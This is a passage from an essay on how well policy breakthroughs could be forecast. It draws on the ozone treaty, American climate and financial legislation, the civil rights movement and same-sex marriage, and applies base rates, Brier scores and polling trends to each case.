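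The Montreal Protocol of September 1987, a treaty limiting the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer, surprised people in the same way. CFCs were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In March 1985 governments meeting in Vienna had agreed to cooperate on research but not to limit production. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that knowledgeable observers had long thought the treaty impossible, because the science was so complex and the countries' positions so far apart. A negotiator has reason to exaggerate the difficulty of his success, but the weak Vienna agreement supports his account.

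Two things changed between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which existing models had not predicted. The discovery alarmed the public, but researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused the loss. A change in industry's position may have mattered more. In September 1986 American CFC producers and users, who had fought further rules for years, said they would accept an international limit on growth. They faced a lawsuit and possible new laws at home, and they preferred a treaty because it would also bind their European competitors.

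Even then industry did not foresee how far the controls would go. The protocol required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify the drastic cuts they wanted. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Within days, and less than three weeks after the letter, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, so a forecaster who had treated the letter as a firm commitment would have been wrong. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out.

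### The climate law that came back

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, passed after many observers had concluded that it would fail. Their pessimism was reasonable, given that the Waxman–Markey climate bill passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate, and that in December 2021 Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia, rejected President Biden's earlier package of climate and social spending. Democrats needed Manchin's vote because the Senate was split 50–50 and no Republican supported the bill.

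On 14 July 2022 newspapers reported that Manchin had told his party's leaders he would not support new climate spending that month. The next day Biden promised to act on climate through executive orders and asked the Senate to pass only the health care measures. John Podesta, a former adviser to President Obama, accused Manchin of having "single-handedly doomed humanity". Thirteen days after the first reports, Manchin and the Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, announced a deal that included about $369 billion for energy and climate. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, and Biden signed it on 16 August.

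Biden and Podesta were reacting to what Manchin had apparently decided, and he and Schumer then resumed their talks in secret. But public information was enough to rule out extreme confidence. Manchin had said he wanted to see the July inflation figures, due on 10 August, before deciding, and the special procedure that let Democrats pass the bill without Republican votes did not expire until the end of September. A forecaster who gave the bill a 10% chance on 15 July, with eleven weeks left, would have a Brier score of 0.81 on that question, while one who allowed more for Manchin changing his mind and gave it 30% would have a better score of 0.49.

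This case does not fit the cascades that Granovetter and Kuran described, because no hidden majority came into the open and opinion on climate change hardly moved that month. When one person has the deciding vote, forecasters have to predict that person's decision, and polls are almost useless for that.

### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

Republicans reversed much of this policy after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. A tax and spending law he signed on 4 July 2025 ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and cut short those for wind and solar power. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding", the conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars depended on that finding.

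Forecasts of what would happen to climate policy if Trump won were good. He had campaigned on ending Biden's climate policies. *Mandate for Leadership*, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 plan for the next Republican administration, called for a review of the endangerment finding. In March 2024 the climate news site Carbon Brief estimated that a Trump victory could add about 4 billion tonnes to American emissions by 2030, assuming he would undo Biden's main measures. But the best-known election models gave Trump about an even chance on the eve of the vote, so a well-informed forecaster in 2024 could hardly have given the reversal much more than a 50% chance.

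The extent of the reversal was harder to foresee. Many supporters of the 2022 law expected its subsidies to protect it, because most of the new factories were in Republican districts. They had some evidence, since 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson in August 2024 not to repeal the energy credits prematurely, and Johnson said he would use "a scalpel and not a sledgehammer". The subsidies saved part of the law, but less than its supporters had hoped. Credits for nuclear power and battery storage lasted longer than those for wind and solar.

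Trump's first term was also a poor guide to his second. Between 2017 and 2021 the EPA weakened many climate rules but left the endangerment finding alone, partly because its lawyers and many companies doubted that a repeal would survive in court. A forecaster who relied on that precedent would have expected weaker rules again, which the next Democratic president could tighten as Biden had. This time the EPA argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change. If the courts accept that, a later administration would need a new law from Congress to restore the rules.

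## Does a financial crisis predict new financial regulation?

Environmental policy breakthroughs had varied triggers, such as a rivalry between presidential candidates and one senator's change of mind. Finance scholars have proposed a simpler rule, that new regulation follows a crash. This forecast is conditional on a crash, and it can be tested against three centuries of crashes and laws.

### Three centuries of crashes

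Falling securities prices led to bursts of regulation in England and the United States, according to Stuart Banner in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997). Every rule on share trading that Parliament considered in the eighteenth century came right after a sustained fall in prices. New York passed the first significant American securities law after the crash of 1792, and the federal securities acts followed the crash of 1929. Speculators in both countries took up every faster source of news, from express stagecoaches to the telegraph, but none of these technologies led to a burst of regulation.

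Banner calls this a general trend, not an absolute rule. His dates also allow a rough check of how well price falls predict attempts to regulate. He lists six sustained price falls in England between 1720 and the early 1770s. Parliament considered new rules during or soon after five of them, though it did not pass all of those rules.

Banner argues that public opinion of speculators hardly changes. People have suspected them of gambling and deceit since the 1690s, but while prices rise, too many people are making money for restrictions to be popular. A crash removes that opposition. In a paper for a conference on how computers would affect securities law, he wrote that a crash was the event most likely to bring new regulation. Five years later, after the dot-com crash, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Banner had given no date or probability, but his conditional forecast was right.

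### Counting laws in calm years

To know how much a crisis adds, a forecaster also needs the rate of new laws in calm years. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, provides it for American banking. Her "iron law" holds that Congress always responds to a financial crisis with legislation, and that this legislation increases regulation. She took three crises from economists' lists (1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10) and 25 important banking laws from a list kept by the federal deposit insurer, the FDIC. A law counts as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Ten laws met that test, and each crisis produced at least two. Her statistical results imply these yearly rates:

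| Years from 1927 to 2010 | Number of years | Years with an important banking law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a crisis or within two years of its end | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| All other years | 63 | 12 | 19% |

A crisis made a law about two and a half times as likely in a given year. Crisis laws also contained more restrictive words such as "shall" and "must", with an average of 1,220 against 339 in other laws.

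A perfect record across only three crises is compatible with a true rate anywhere above about 29%. Economists also dated the crises afterwards, and someone living through 1985 might not have known that a crisis was under way. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) used a different measure of a law's importance and found that the rule fits securities laws strongly but banking laws far less well. Romano considers the paper's list of laws unsuitable for testing her claim.

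*Corporate Scandals and Regulation* uses a much larger sample of more than 2,000 scandals in 26 countries over 200 years. According to a summary published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, regulation tends to follow scandals but does not seem to curb later misconduct, partly because companies move into areas the new rules don't cover. That would help explain why financial crises keep recurring despite repeated legislation, the puzzle that Gorton and Zhang (2025) address in *Why Financial Crises Recur*.

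### Does the reform last?

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, uses Mancur Olson's theory of groups to explain why reform comes in bursts. Scattered investors usually lose to the smaller and richer financial industry, but a crisis encourages ambitious politicians to organize them. Gould and Van Loo (2025) point out that preventing a future crisis usually imposes costs now, which members of Congress facing re-election would rather avoid.

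Once the crisis is over, the industry regains its advantage, so Coffee expects weak enforcement and then gradual repeal, a pattern he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Romano expects the rules to stay because a law is as hard to repeal as to pass, and big banks that have already paid to comply may like rules that keep smaller rivals out. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said that regulation acted as "a bit of a moat" around its business. When Romano counted restrictive words in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2015, the total rose with only a few short dips.

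Word counts are weak evidence of how strictly officials enforce the rules, so Coffee could still be right about enforcement. Coffee (2018) described American policy since the JOBS Act of 2012, which relaxed securities rules for smaller companies, as moving almost entirely towards deregulation, and legislation partly supports him. In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, but it left most of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act in place. A forecaster could reasonably expect a crisis law to be partly weakened within ten years, but full repeal seems less likely.

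*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, extends the pattern to ten booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish crisis of the 2000s. In almost all of them, governments loosened regulation or supervision during the boom and tightened it after the bust, usually under a new ruling party. Sweden in the 1990s fits least well, possibly because its supervision had not weakened. Dagher also wrote in January 2018 that the United States was probably about to deregulate. The law enacted that May confirmed this prediction, but the president had already promised deregulation.

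Dagher chose ten of the most infamous crises, so his sample cannot show how often smaller crises lead to no new regulation. His first case is also an awkward example of regulation following a crisis, because Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which restricted new companies, in June 1720, before South Sea shares collapsed.

### When could anyone tell that a law was coming?

| Law | Trigger | When a law began to look likely | Signed |
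|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act | Crash of October 1929 | November 1932 | May 1933 |
| Securities Exchange Act | Crash of October 1929 | March 1933 | June 1934 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Collapse of Enron, late 2001 | April 2002 for a mild law, July 2002 for a strict one | July 2002 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | November 2008 | July 2010 |

For three of these laws, the signal was an election. Congress passed no federal securities law while Herbert Hoover was president, so a forecaster who expected one within two years of the 1929 crash would have been wrong. The Democrats' 1932 platform promised to make sellers of securities disclose the truth about them, so Franklin Roosevelt's victory that November made a law likely. In March 1933 he asked Congress for one and said regulation of the stock exchanges should follow.

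Sarbanes-Oxley came much faster. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress held many hearings, and the House passed a mild bill in April 2002. The Senate's stricter bill left committee in June but seemed unlikely to pass. On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 on 15 July, and President George W. Bush signed the final version on 30 July. *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) notes that only one of the law's main corporate governance requirements had appeared in the House bill, in a weaker form. Someone who predicted in May that a law would pass could easily have been wrong about what it would contain.

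After the 2008 election, with a Democratic president and large majorities in Congress, most informed people expected a financial reform law. The law took another 20 months to pass, and by then the Democrats had lost a Senate seat. Even after the most severe crisis since the 1930s, the bill had no votes to spare in the Senate, where it passed 60 to 39 and needed 60 votes to get past a filibuster.

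### What share prices showed about Sarbanes-Oxley

Investors had money at stake on whether Sarbanes-Oxley would pass, so researchers have used share prices to infer how investors judged the law. An event study measures how share prices moved on days when news changed a law's chance of passing, then subtracts the movement that would have happened anyway to get the abnormal return.

Sarbanes-Oxley covered nearly every company listed in the United States, which left no obvious American group for comparison. Zhang (2007), in *Economic consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, used foreign companies whose shares did not trade there. In simplified form,

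abnormal return = US return − (a + b × foreign return)

where a and b describe how the two markets moved together over the 100 trading days before 28 December 2001. Around four key events the American market fell by 15.35%. The abnormal part of that fall was between 3.76% and 8.21%, depending on the method, which suggests that investors expected the law to cost companies more than it was worth.

*Event studies*, a chapter of an online accounting textbook, reruns one version of the calculation with Canadian shares as the benchmark. The total fall was almost the same, at 15.2%, but the abnormal part was only 3.18%, compared with Zhang's 8.21%. An abnormal fall that small could easily be chance. The four key events also seem to be the ones around which the market had moved significantly, so Zhang probably chose them by their outcome.

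Other researchers found gains:

- *The Sarbanes-Oxley act of 2002 and capital-market behavior* reports that share prices rose on news that made the law more likely and fell on news that made it less likely.
- Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jorgensen (2007), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, looked at companies whose own executives lobbied against strict rules. In the four and a half months before the law passed, their shares returned about 10% more than those of less affected companies.
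- Chhaochharia and Grinstein, in *Corporate Governance and Firm Value*, found that among companies furthest from complying, large ones gained and small ones lost.

In *Was the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 really this costly?*, a published discussion of Zhang's paper, Leuz (2007) praised the paper's care with statistical significance but pointed to evidence that the act had benefits. The dispute is hard to settle because WorldCom and other scandals were breaking in the same weeks and could have moved American shares more than foreign ones.

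Even an abnormal return caused only by news about the law would not show how likely investors thought the law was. The change in share price is roughly the law's expected effect on the company's value multiplied by the change in the law's probability. If a law would cut the company's value by 10% and its probability rises from 50% to 90%, shares fall by 4%. They fall by the same amount if the law would cut the company's value by 5% and its probability rises from 10% to 90%.

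### Proposals already in the drawer

Romano argues that Congress has little information and little time in a crisis, so it adopts "off-the-rack solutions" that often fit the problem badly (*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*). Sarbanes-Oxley stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had tried to restrict these sales in 2000, and its former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, testified for a ban. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer agency for financial products in 2007, and Dodd-Frank created one. Dodd-Frank also made companies report whether their minerals came from the war zone in Congo. Fortune's *What Dodd-Frank left unfinished in financial reform* (2015) complained that this provision had nothing to do with the financial crisis.

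A forecaster could therefore list the proposals that already have a sponsor and a draft, and expect some of them to appear in the next crisis law. This predicts a law's subjects better than its details. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a history of seven major laws, argues that such proposals rarely survive unchanged. After the banking panic of 1907, Senator Nelson Aldrich's commission designed a central reserve association under bankers' control. The Democrats' 1912 platform rejected it. Woodrow Wilson won that year's election and used much of Aldrich's technical work, but he put a government board in Washington in charge. The resulting system became the Federal Reserve in 1913. In 2002 the original Senate bill only required companies to disclose loans to their executives, but the final law banned them.

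### Should crisis laws expire?

Romano thinks crisis laws are hasty and hard to repeal, so she wants them to include sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) explains that legislators would then reconsider the law after the urgency of the crisis had passed. Under her plan, Congress would write the review criteria into the original law and carry out the review five or six years later.

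Her critics dispute both her account of the problem and her remedy. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepts that Sarbanes-Oxley was unevenly drafted but thinks it improved how companies are run. He found no definitive data, though, on whether some provisions were worth their cost. Coffee accepts that reform laws often contain flaws, but says that Congress and regulators usually remove those flaws quickly once the industry has recovered its influence. If he is right, a sunset clause would make a law's supporters win the vote again when public attention is lowest.

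After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance, with a sunset clause that would end it in 2005. By the end of 2019 it had extended the programme four times, with a lapse of less than two weeks in 2015. This is only weak evidence that Congress would renew other crisis laws, because insurers and property owners wanted the programme, whereas banks would often be glad to see a rule on them expire. A sunset clause is still useful to forecasters because, as with the farm bill, they know in advance when the law will come up for renewal.

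### Crashes without laws, and a law without a crash

On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than 20% in one day. A presidential task force recommended that a single agency coordinate the rules across markets. Congress did not adopt this proposal, and its main response was a modest 1990 law that gave the SEC more emergency powers. In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a large investment fund, nearly failed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York got 14 banks and securities firms to rescue it. Congress did not regulate such funds. Weeks later it temporarily blocked a regulator from writing new rules for derivatives, which the fund had used heavily, and in 2000 it exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. In spring 2023 three large regional banks failed, and Congress passed no major banking law in response that year or the next.

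Dagher found that countries tightened regulation more after crises that cost the government more, which may explain these exceptions. The 1987 crash did not cause a recession, private firms paid for the 1998 rescue, and the 2023 losses fell mainly on investors and other banks. But the Enron and WorldCom scandals also cost the government little, and Congress still tightened regulation. With so few cases, many explanations like this one will fit.

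Laws also pass without a crisis. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* lists close elections and a merger of giant banks among the triggers, and calls it "nearly impossible" to predict which events will lead to a law. Cryptocurrency provides examples of both a crisis without a prompt law and a law without a new crisis. The digital currency TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022, and the exchange FTX went bankrupt that November. Many people expected legislation, but none passed in that Congress or the next. The GENIUS Act was signed in July 2025, under a president who supported the industry and with no recent crash. It regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, and requires their issuers to hold safe reserves. The act could be seen as a late response to 2022, but it falls outside Romano's two-year limit.

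On the day the House gave final approval to the GENIUS Act, it also passed the CLARITY Act, which would settle how the government classifies and regulates other digital assets. Both bills had the same president's support and much of the same industry behind them. Yet the CLARITY Act was still not law almost 15 months later, on 10 October 2026, when traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, gave it a 5% chance, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). The article presents this as the chance that the bill will ever pass, but such contracts normally have a deadline, so the price may only mean that traders doubted the bill would pass by then.

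### Using the rule before the crisis comes

Romano's figures show how much the rule is worth to someone forecasting next year's banking legislation. Three crises began in 84 years, which is a base rate of about 3.6% a year. If the chance of an important law is 48% in a crisis year and 19% otherwise, then

0.036 × 0.48 + 0.964 × 0.19 ≈ 0.20

In a calm year, knowing that new financial regulation is more likely after a crisis raises the forecast probability of regulation from 19% to 20%. If warning signs raised the chance of a crisis to 30%, the forecast would be about 28%. It reaches 48% only once a crisis has arrived. Even then, it would help to consider who holds the presidency and Congress, and whether an election is near.

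Good warnings of a crisis can come years too soon. According to Dagher, Spain's central bank and the European Commission were both worried about a Spanish housing bubble in 2003. The crisis came in 2008, and Spain then overhauled its savings banks, which had been at the centre of it. A forecaster who trusted the warnings in 2003 and expected a crash to bring reform would have been right about the reform, but at least five years too early.

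## Were the civil rights breakthroughs and same-sex marriage foreseen?

American sociologists, by their own president's account, missed the civil rights mobilization of the early 1960s altogether. In an address to the American Sociological Association, Everett Hughes asked why social scientists, and sociologists in particular, had not foreseen the explosion of collective action by Black Americans. He spoke in Los Angeles on 28 August 1963 (Becker and Thorne, 1983, *Everett Cherrington Hughes*), the same day about 250,000 people marched on Washington.

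Hughes's answer, republished in Spanish as *Relaciones raciales e imaginación sociológica* (Hughes, 2012), was that the movement's aims and ideas were old and his colleagues knew that Black Americans would not accept their position forever, but they did not foresee the movement's urgency. He blamed their habit of projecting moderate trends a few years ahead. He thought a better model was something simmering over a low flame until it explodes. Each gain in education and income made the remaining barriers more painful, so pressure rose while conditions improved. He also thought that professional training confined sociologists to small hypotheses and small sets of facts.

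Hughes wanted sociologists to imagine a much wider range of futures, including wildly improbable ones, so that somebody would eventually get a prediction right. But nobody could tell beforehand who that would be, and Cal, the forecaster who says 90% to everything, has the same problem. Imagination was not a reliable safeguard either. C. Wright Mills, who had published *The Sociological Imagination* in 1959, admitted in a letter the next year that he had never been interested in "what is called 'the Negro problem'". Howison (2008), in *Chasing the Ghost of C. Wright Mills*, thinks Mills's theories had no place for political action outside the older kinds of organization.

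McKee (1993), in *Sociology and the Race Problem*, looked for the cause in what sociologists assumed. According to a review by Jaret (1995), he found that most of them held three mistaken beliefs:

- Modernization would gradually dissolve racial identities.
- White prejudice and power were too strong for Black Americans to challenge directly, so they had to work with white allies for gradual reform.
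- Black communities were too poor, apathetic and badly led to act.

Anyone who believed the last two would have given a mass movement a very low probability, whatever the latest survey showed.

### What Myrdal predicted in 1944

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal had been much bolder. In the preface to *An American Dilemma* (1944), his study of American race relations, he gave as his main conclusion that "not since Reconstruction has there been more reason to anticipate fundamental changes". Reconstruction was the period after the Civil War. Myrdal called the existing balance between the races unstable and complained that most writers still treated it as static. He also expected Black Americans to become steadily less accommodating and wrote that they would "organize for defense and offense".

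The sociologist Stephen Steinberg gives Myrdal less credit. According to a summary by NCJRS (1995), a US government research library, Steinberg argued in a 1995 book that Myrdal failed to anticipate Black insurgency, and that change came from the grass roots, the opposite of what Myrdal's theory implied. Both views have some merit. Myrdal did predict that Black Americans would organize, but he placed much of his hope in the consciences of white Americans, whose "better selves" he thought were on the same side. He also expected a war against Nazi racism to sharpen the conflict between American ideals and practice, but White (2016) found that the war changed white racial attitudes less than people often claim.

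Myrdal correctly predicted the direction of change, against the prevailing view. He gave no date beyond "the near future", and Congress passed the decisive law 20 years later. Even so, his collaborator Arnold Rose wrote in a postscript to the twentieth-anniversary edition that change had come considerably faster "than was generally anticipated at the time" (quoted in Marland-Hall, 2025). Rose wrote this before the events of 1963.

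### Attention jumped while attitudes drifted

In 1948, 9% of Americans named race as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Race Relations as the Nation's Most Important Problem*. The figure reached 27% in 1957, when President Eisenhower sent troops to protect nine Black students at a school in Little Rock, Arkansas. It then fell, but in September 1963, after the March on Washington, it was 52%, the highest Gallup has recorded for race. It passed 40% several times around the passage of the Civil Rights Act in July 1964. By February 1965 it was 26%, according to PBS's *Despite mixed views on civil rights in 1965, Americans largely supported Selma* (2015).

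White attitudes moved much more steadily. In *American Attitudes toward Race Relations*, Smith and Sheatsley tracked answers to a question that interviewers had asked since 1942, whether Black and white students should go to the same schools.

| Year | Whites who said "same schools" |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 30% |
| 1956 | 49% |
| 1963 | 63% |
| 1970 | 74% |
| 1984 | 90% |

A straight line through the 1942 and 1963 figures, extended to 1984, would have given a forecast of 96%, only six points too high. Between 1963 and 1984 there were riots, assassinations and a fierce dispute over busing children to distant schools. A 1971 report in the same series, Scientific American's *Attitudes toward Racial Integration*, concluded that the recent racial strife had not affected the trend. Support for equal treatment on buses, in jobs and in housing rose in much the same way.

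Averaged over schools, neighbourhoods and transport, white support for integration grew by 1.1 points a year from 1942 to 1956 and by 2.1 points a year from 1956 to 1963. But a rise of two points a year is no sign that a major law is about to pass, and these series covered only white people's views. Hughes's colleagues had missed the change in what Black Americans were ready to do.

Opinion on the law moved faster than opinion on the principle. A report from NORC, the survey centre which asked most of these questions, cites Gallup polls on whether Congress should guarantee everyone service in hotels, restaurants and theatres. Support rose from 49% in June 1963 to 61% in January 1964, with 71% in favour in the North and 20% in the South. A rise of 12 points in seven months is several times the usual pace, but the March on Washington and President Kennedy's assassination both fell within those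 months, and the polls cannot show how much each contributed.

### What Washington expected

On 28 February 1963 Kennedy sent Congress a strongly worded message on civil rights, but its proposals were weak, mainly improvements to voting rights law and an extension of an advisory commission. The political scientist Robert Loevy explains in *To End All Segregation* that Kennedy was following the generally accepted view in Washington that no president could get a strong civil rights bill through Congress.

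There was good evidence for that view. Senator James Eastland of Mississippi, who chaired the committee that handled civil rights, had killed more than 100 such bills. Southern senators could also filibuster, talking until a bill's sponsors gave up, and stopping them took 67 votes. The Senate had never stopped a civil rights filibuster, and most observers thought it highly unlikely that 67 senators would vote to do so. Lobbyists for more than 70 civil rights organizations met in March and decided that Kennedy's bill was hardly worth fighting for. They mainly hoped he would do better in a second term.

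In April and May 1963, Martin Luther King and other leaders organized demonstrations against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. The police used dogs, fire hoses and electric cattle prods on marchers, many of them schoolchildren, and television showed it nightly. A congressional aide later said that Birmingham had "changed the entire emotional climate on the Hill". On 31 May, President Kennedy decided to propose a much stronger civil rights bill. On 10 June 1964, 71 senators voted to end the filibuster, four more than necessary, and President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act on 2 July.

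A forecaster in March 1963 who relied on the Senate's record would have put the chance of a strong civil rights law by mid-1964 at perhaps a few per cent. That forecast would have scored very badly, and I see no evidence that better information was available in Washington.

The organizers were better placed than any observer to foresee the breakthrough. They had picked Birmingham because of its reputation for defending segregation, and King argued that if they could "crack Birmingham" they could crack the South. A year earlier he had joined a similar campaign in Albany, Georgia, where the police chief arrested hundreds of protesters without violence in front of the cameras. Albany stayed segregated and no federal bill followed. The NORC report likewise notes that King succeeded most where he met the most violent opposition. A useful forecast in early 1963 would therefore have been conditional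 on how one police commissioner behaved. Violence did not always lead to legislation, though. After a mob burned a bus carrying civil rights activists in Alabama in 1961, the result was a federal order on bus stations, with no new law from Congress.

### Did protest cause the jump?

In 1961, 57% of Americans told Gallup that sit-ins, "Freedom Buses" and other demonstrations would hurt the chances of integration in the South, according to NORC. A forecast of backlash based on that poll would have been wrong about the next four years.

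In *Mobilizing Public Opinion* (2002), the political scientist Taeku Lee studied thousands of letters that Americans wrote to their presidents about race between 1948 and 1965. He found that the letters followed the civil rights movement's actions more closely than they followed politicians, from whom many political scientists think the public takes its cues. Segregationist Southerners were the first to write in large numbers, and whites from elsewhere who sympathized with the movement wrote later. People who write to a president care more than most, so the letters are better evidence of who became active than of what the average voter thought.

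Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares peaceful and violent Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. Peaceful protests, particularly those that police or vigilantes attacked, moved news coverage, speeches in Congress and public concern towards civil rights. Nearby white-majority areas later voted 1.6 to 2.5 points more Democratic. When protesters were violent, attention moved towards crime and disorder.

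Places that had riots may differ in many other ways from places that didn't, so Wasow used the weather to estimate the effect of violence. Rain keeps people indoors, and after King's murder in April 1968, counties with heavy rain had fewer riots than similar dry ones. The rain presumably had no other connection to how people voted that November. Wasow estimated that the riots moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election. The range is wide. The method also fails if rain affects votes in some other way, and the political scientist Jonathan Mellon has listed nearly 200 ways that weather might.

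If Wasow is right, protest can quickly change how important an issue seems to the public, but to predict that change a forecaster has to know which kind of protest is coming and how the authorities will respond.

### How support for same-sex marriage grew

Same-sex marriage is the best documented of all these shifts, because pollsters asked about it often, campaigners wrote down their plans, and a statistician published forecasts for every state. Gallup's polls give the outline:

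| Year | Americans who said the law should recognize same-sex marriages |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% |
| 2004 | 42% |
| 2009 | 40% |
| 2011 | 53% |
| 2015 | 60% |
| 2022 | 71% |
| 2025 | 68% |

Support for same-sex marriage rose partly because younger people replaced older ones, which adds about 0.8 points a year on the rough figures used earlier. A forecaster in 1996 who counted on replacement alone would have expected majority support around 2025. Gallup recorded a majority in 2011 because many people also changed their minds. Support rose by 20 points between 2009 and 2015, and replacement could explain about five of them.

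The sociologist Dawn Baunach, using the General Social Survey, also attributed most of the rise from 1988 to 2010 to people changing their minds and a smaller part to generational replacement. In a 2013 Pew survey, 28% of supporters of same-sex marriage said they had once held a different view, most often citing knowing someone who was gay as the reason for the change. That share is probably too low, since people tend to forget that they used to think differently. Forecasters can calculate replacement decades ahead from the ages of the population, but they have no comparable method for changes of mind, which made up most of the shift.

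Most Americans expected same-sex marriage to be legally recognized before most supported it. In 2004, fewer than a third supported it in Pew's polls, but 59% called its legal recognition inevitable.

### A plan with dates

In 2004 voters in 13 states wrote bans on same-sex marriage into their constitutions. The next year Evan Wolfson, founder of the campaign group Freedom to Marry, and other leaders of gay rights organizations met in Jersey City to agree on a strategy. Matt Coles, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, drafted the resulting paper, *Winning Marriage* (2005). Its targets, for about 2020, became known as 10-10-10-20:

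- ten states with full marriage rights
- ten with civil unions or something close to marriage
- ten with more limited recognition of couples
- twenty with at least some progress on anti-discrimination law or public attitudes

Once enough states had moved, the campaigners expected the Supreme Court or Congress to settle the matter for the whole country.

The campaigners were right about the direction and route of change, but it came sooner than they expected. In May 2013, Rhode Island became the tenth state to legalize same-sex marriage, about seven years ahead of their schedule. A month later, in *United States v. Windsor*, the Supreme Court struck down the law that denied federal recognition to married same-sex couples. Federal judges then overturned one state ban after another, and on 26 June 2015 the Court ruled five to four in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that every state must allow same-sex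 couples to marry.

Several leading gay rights groups were also cautious in court. When the prominent lawyers Theodore Olson and David Boies filed a federal suit against California's ban on same-sex marriage in 2009, the groups thought it was premature and feared a damaging defeat. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2013 on a technicality, without deciding whether states could ban same-sex marriage, so neither the groups nor the lawyers were clearly right. But the Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, six years after the suit was filed, and the groups had thought such a ruling was still far off.

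One of the best dated forecasts of same-sex marriage came from an opponent, Justice Antonin Scalia. He warned in 2003, when the Court struck down laws against gay sex, that its reasoning left marriage bans on "pretty shaky grounds". Dissenting in *Windsor*, he predicted that the Court would strike down the state bans too, "maybe next Term". It did so one term later than that. Dissenting judges often exaggerate where a ruling will lead, so his success is weak evidence that dissents are good forecasts in general. Models that predict Supreme Court rulings would not have helped in 2005, because they need a pending case.

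A plan is also different from a forecast. Wolfson and his colleagues were trying to achieve their targets, and people read their paper today because the campaign won. Many movements have drawn up equally detailed timetables that are now forgotten.

### Silver's forecast for every state

In April 2009, after Iowa's supreme court legalized same-sex marriage, the statistician Nate Silver asked on his website FiveThirtyEight when voters in each state would reject a ban. He fitted a regression, a formula for the best straight-line relationship, to the results of about 30 earlier state votes:

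vote for a ban = a + b × R + c × E − d × t

Here R is the share of adults in the state who said religion was an important part of their daily lives, E is the share who were white evangelicals, and t is the year. The vote for a ban fell by d, slightly under two points, each year. R, E and t together explained about three-quarters of the variation in results. The model predicted that a ban in Iowa would get 56% of the vote in 2009 and about 50% in 2012. It predicted that a ban would start losing by 2009 in 11 states and in 2024 in Mississippi, the last state.

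Six statewide votes over the next three and a half years tested it:

| Vote | Year a ban would first lose, by Silver's model | Result | Model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, November 2009 | 2009 or earlier | Voters repealed same-sex marriage, 53–47 | No |
| North Carolina, May 2012 | 2019 | Ban passed, 61–39 | Yes |
| Minnesota, November 2012 | 2013 | Ban failed | No, by a year |
| Maine, November 2012 | 2009 or earlier | Voters approved same-sex marriage, 53–47 | Yes |
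| Maryland, November 2012 | 2012 | Voters approved it, 52–48 | Yes |
| Washington, November 2012 | 2009 or earlier | Voters approved it, 54–46 | Yes |

Silver got four of the six votes right. A forecaster who relied on the base rate would have got only two right, and only one of the five in 2012, because opponents of same-sex marriage had won nearly every statewide vote before 2009. Silver's two mistakes were in close votes and went in opposite directions, which suggests ordinary error more than a consistent bias.

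The faster the trend, the more precise such a date can be. If the vote for a ban falls by two points a year, a four-point error in the predicted vote moves the predicted date by two years. If it falls by half a point a year, the same error moves the date by eight years. Silver could give useful dates because opinion was changing fast and steadily, and because about 30 states had already voted on nearly the same question.

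Maine's 2009 vote also exposed a problem with polls, several of which had suggested a close race or a narrow win for same-sex marriage. Patrick Egan, a political scientist, compared a decade of polls on such ballot measures with the results and found that they had usually understated the vote for a ban by several points. He found little evidence that preference falsification, the obvious explanation, was the cause.

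Silver had forecast what voters in each state would do and when. The Supreme Court ruled before the later dates arrived, so his 2024 forecast for Mississippi was never tested by a vote.

### Expected changes that did not come

In March 1972 the Senate voted 84 to 8 for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have added a ban on sex discrimination to the Constitution. It needed ratification by 38 states, and 30 had ratified it within about a year. Most polls showed majorities in favour and both parties' platforms supported it, so ratification looked close to certain.

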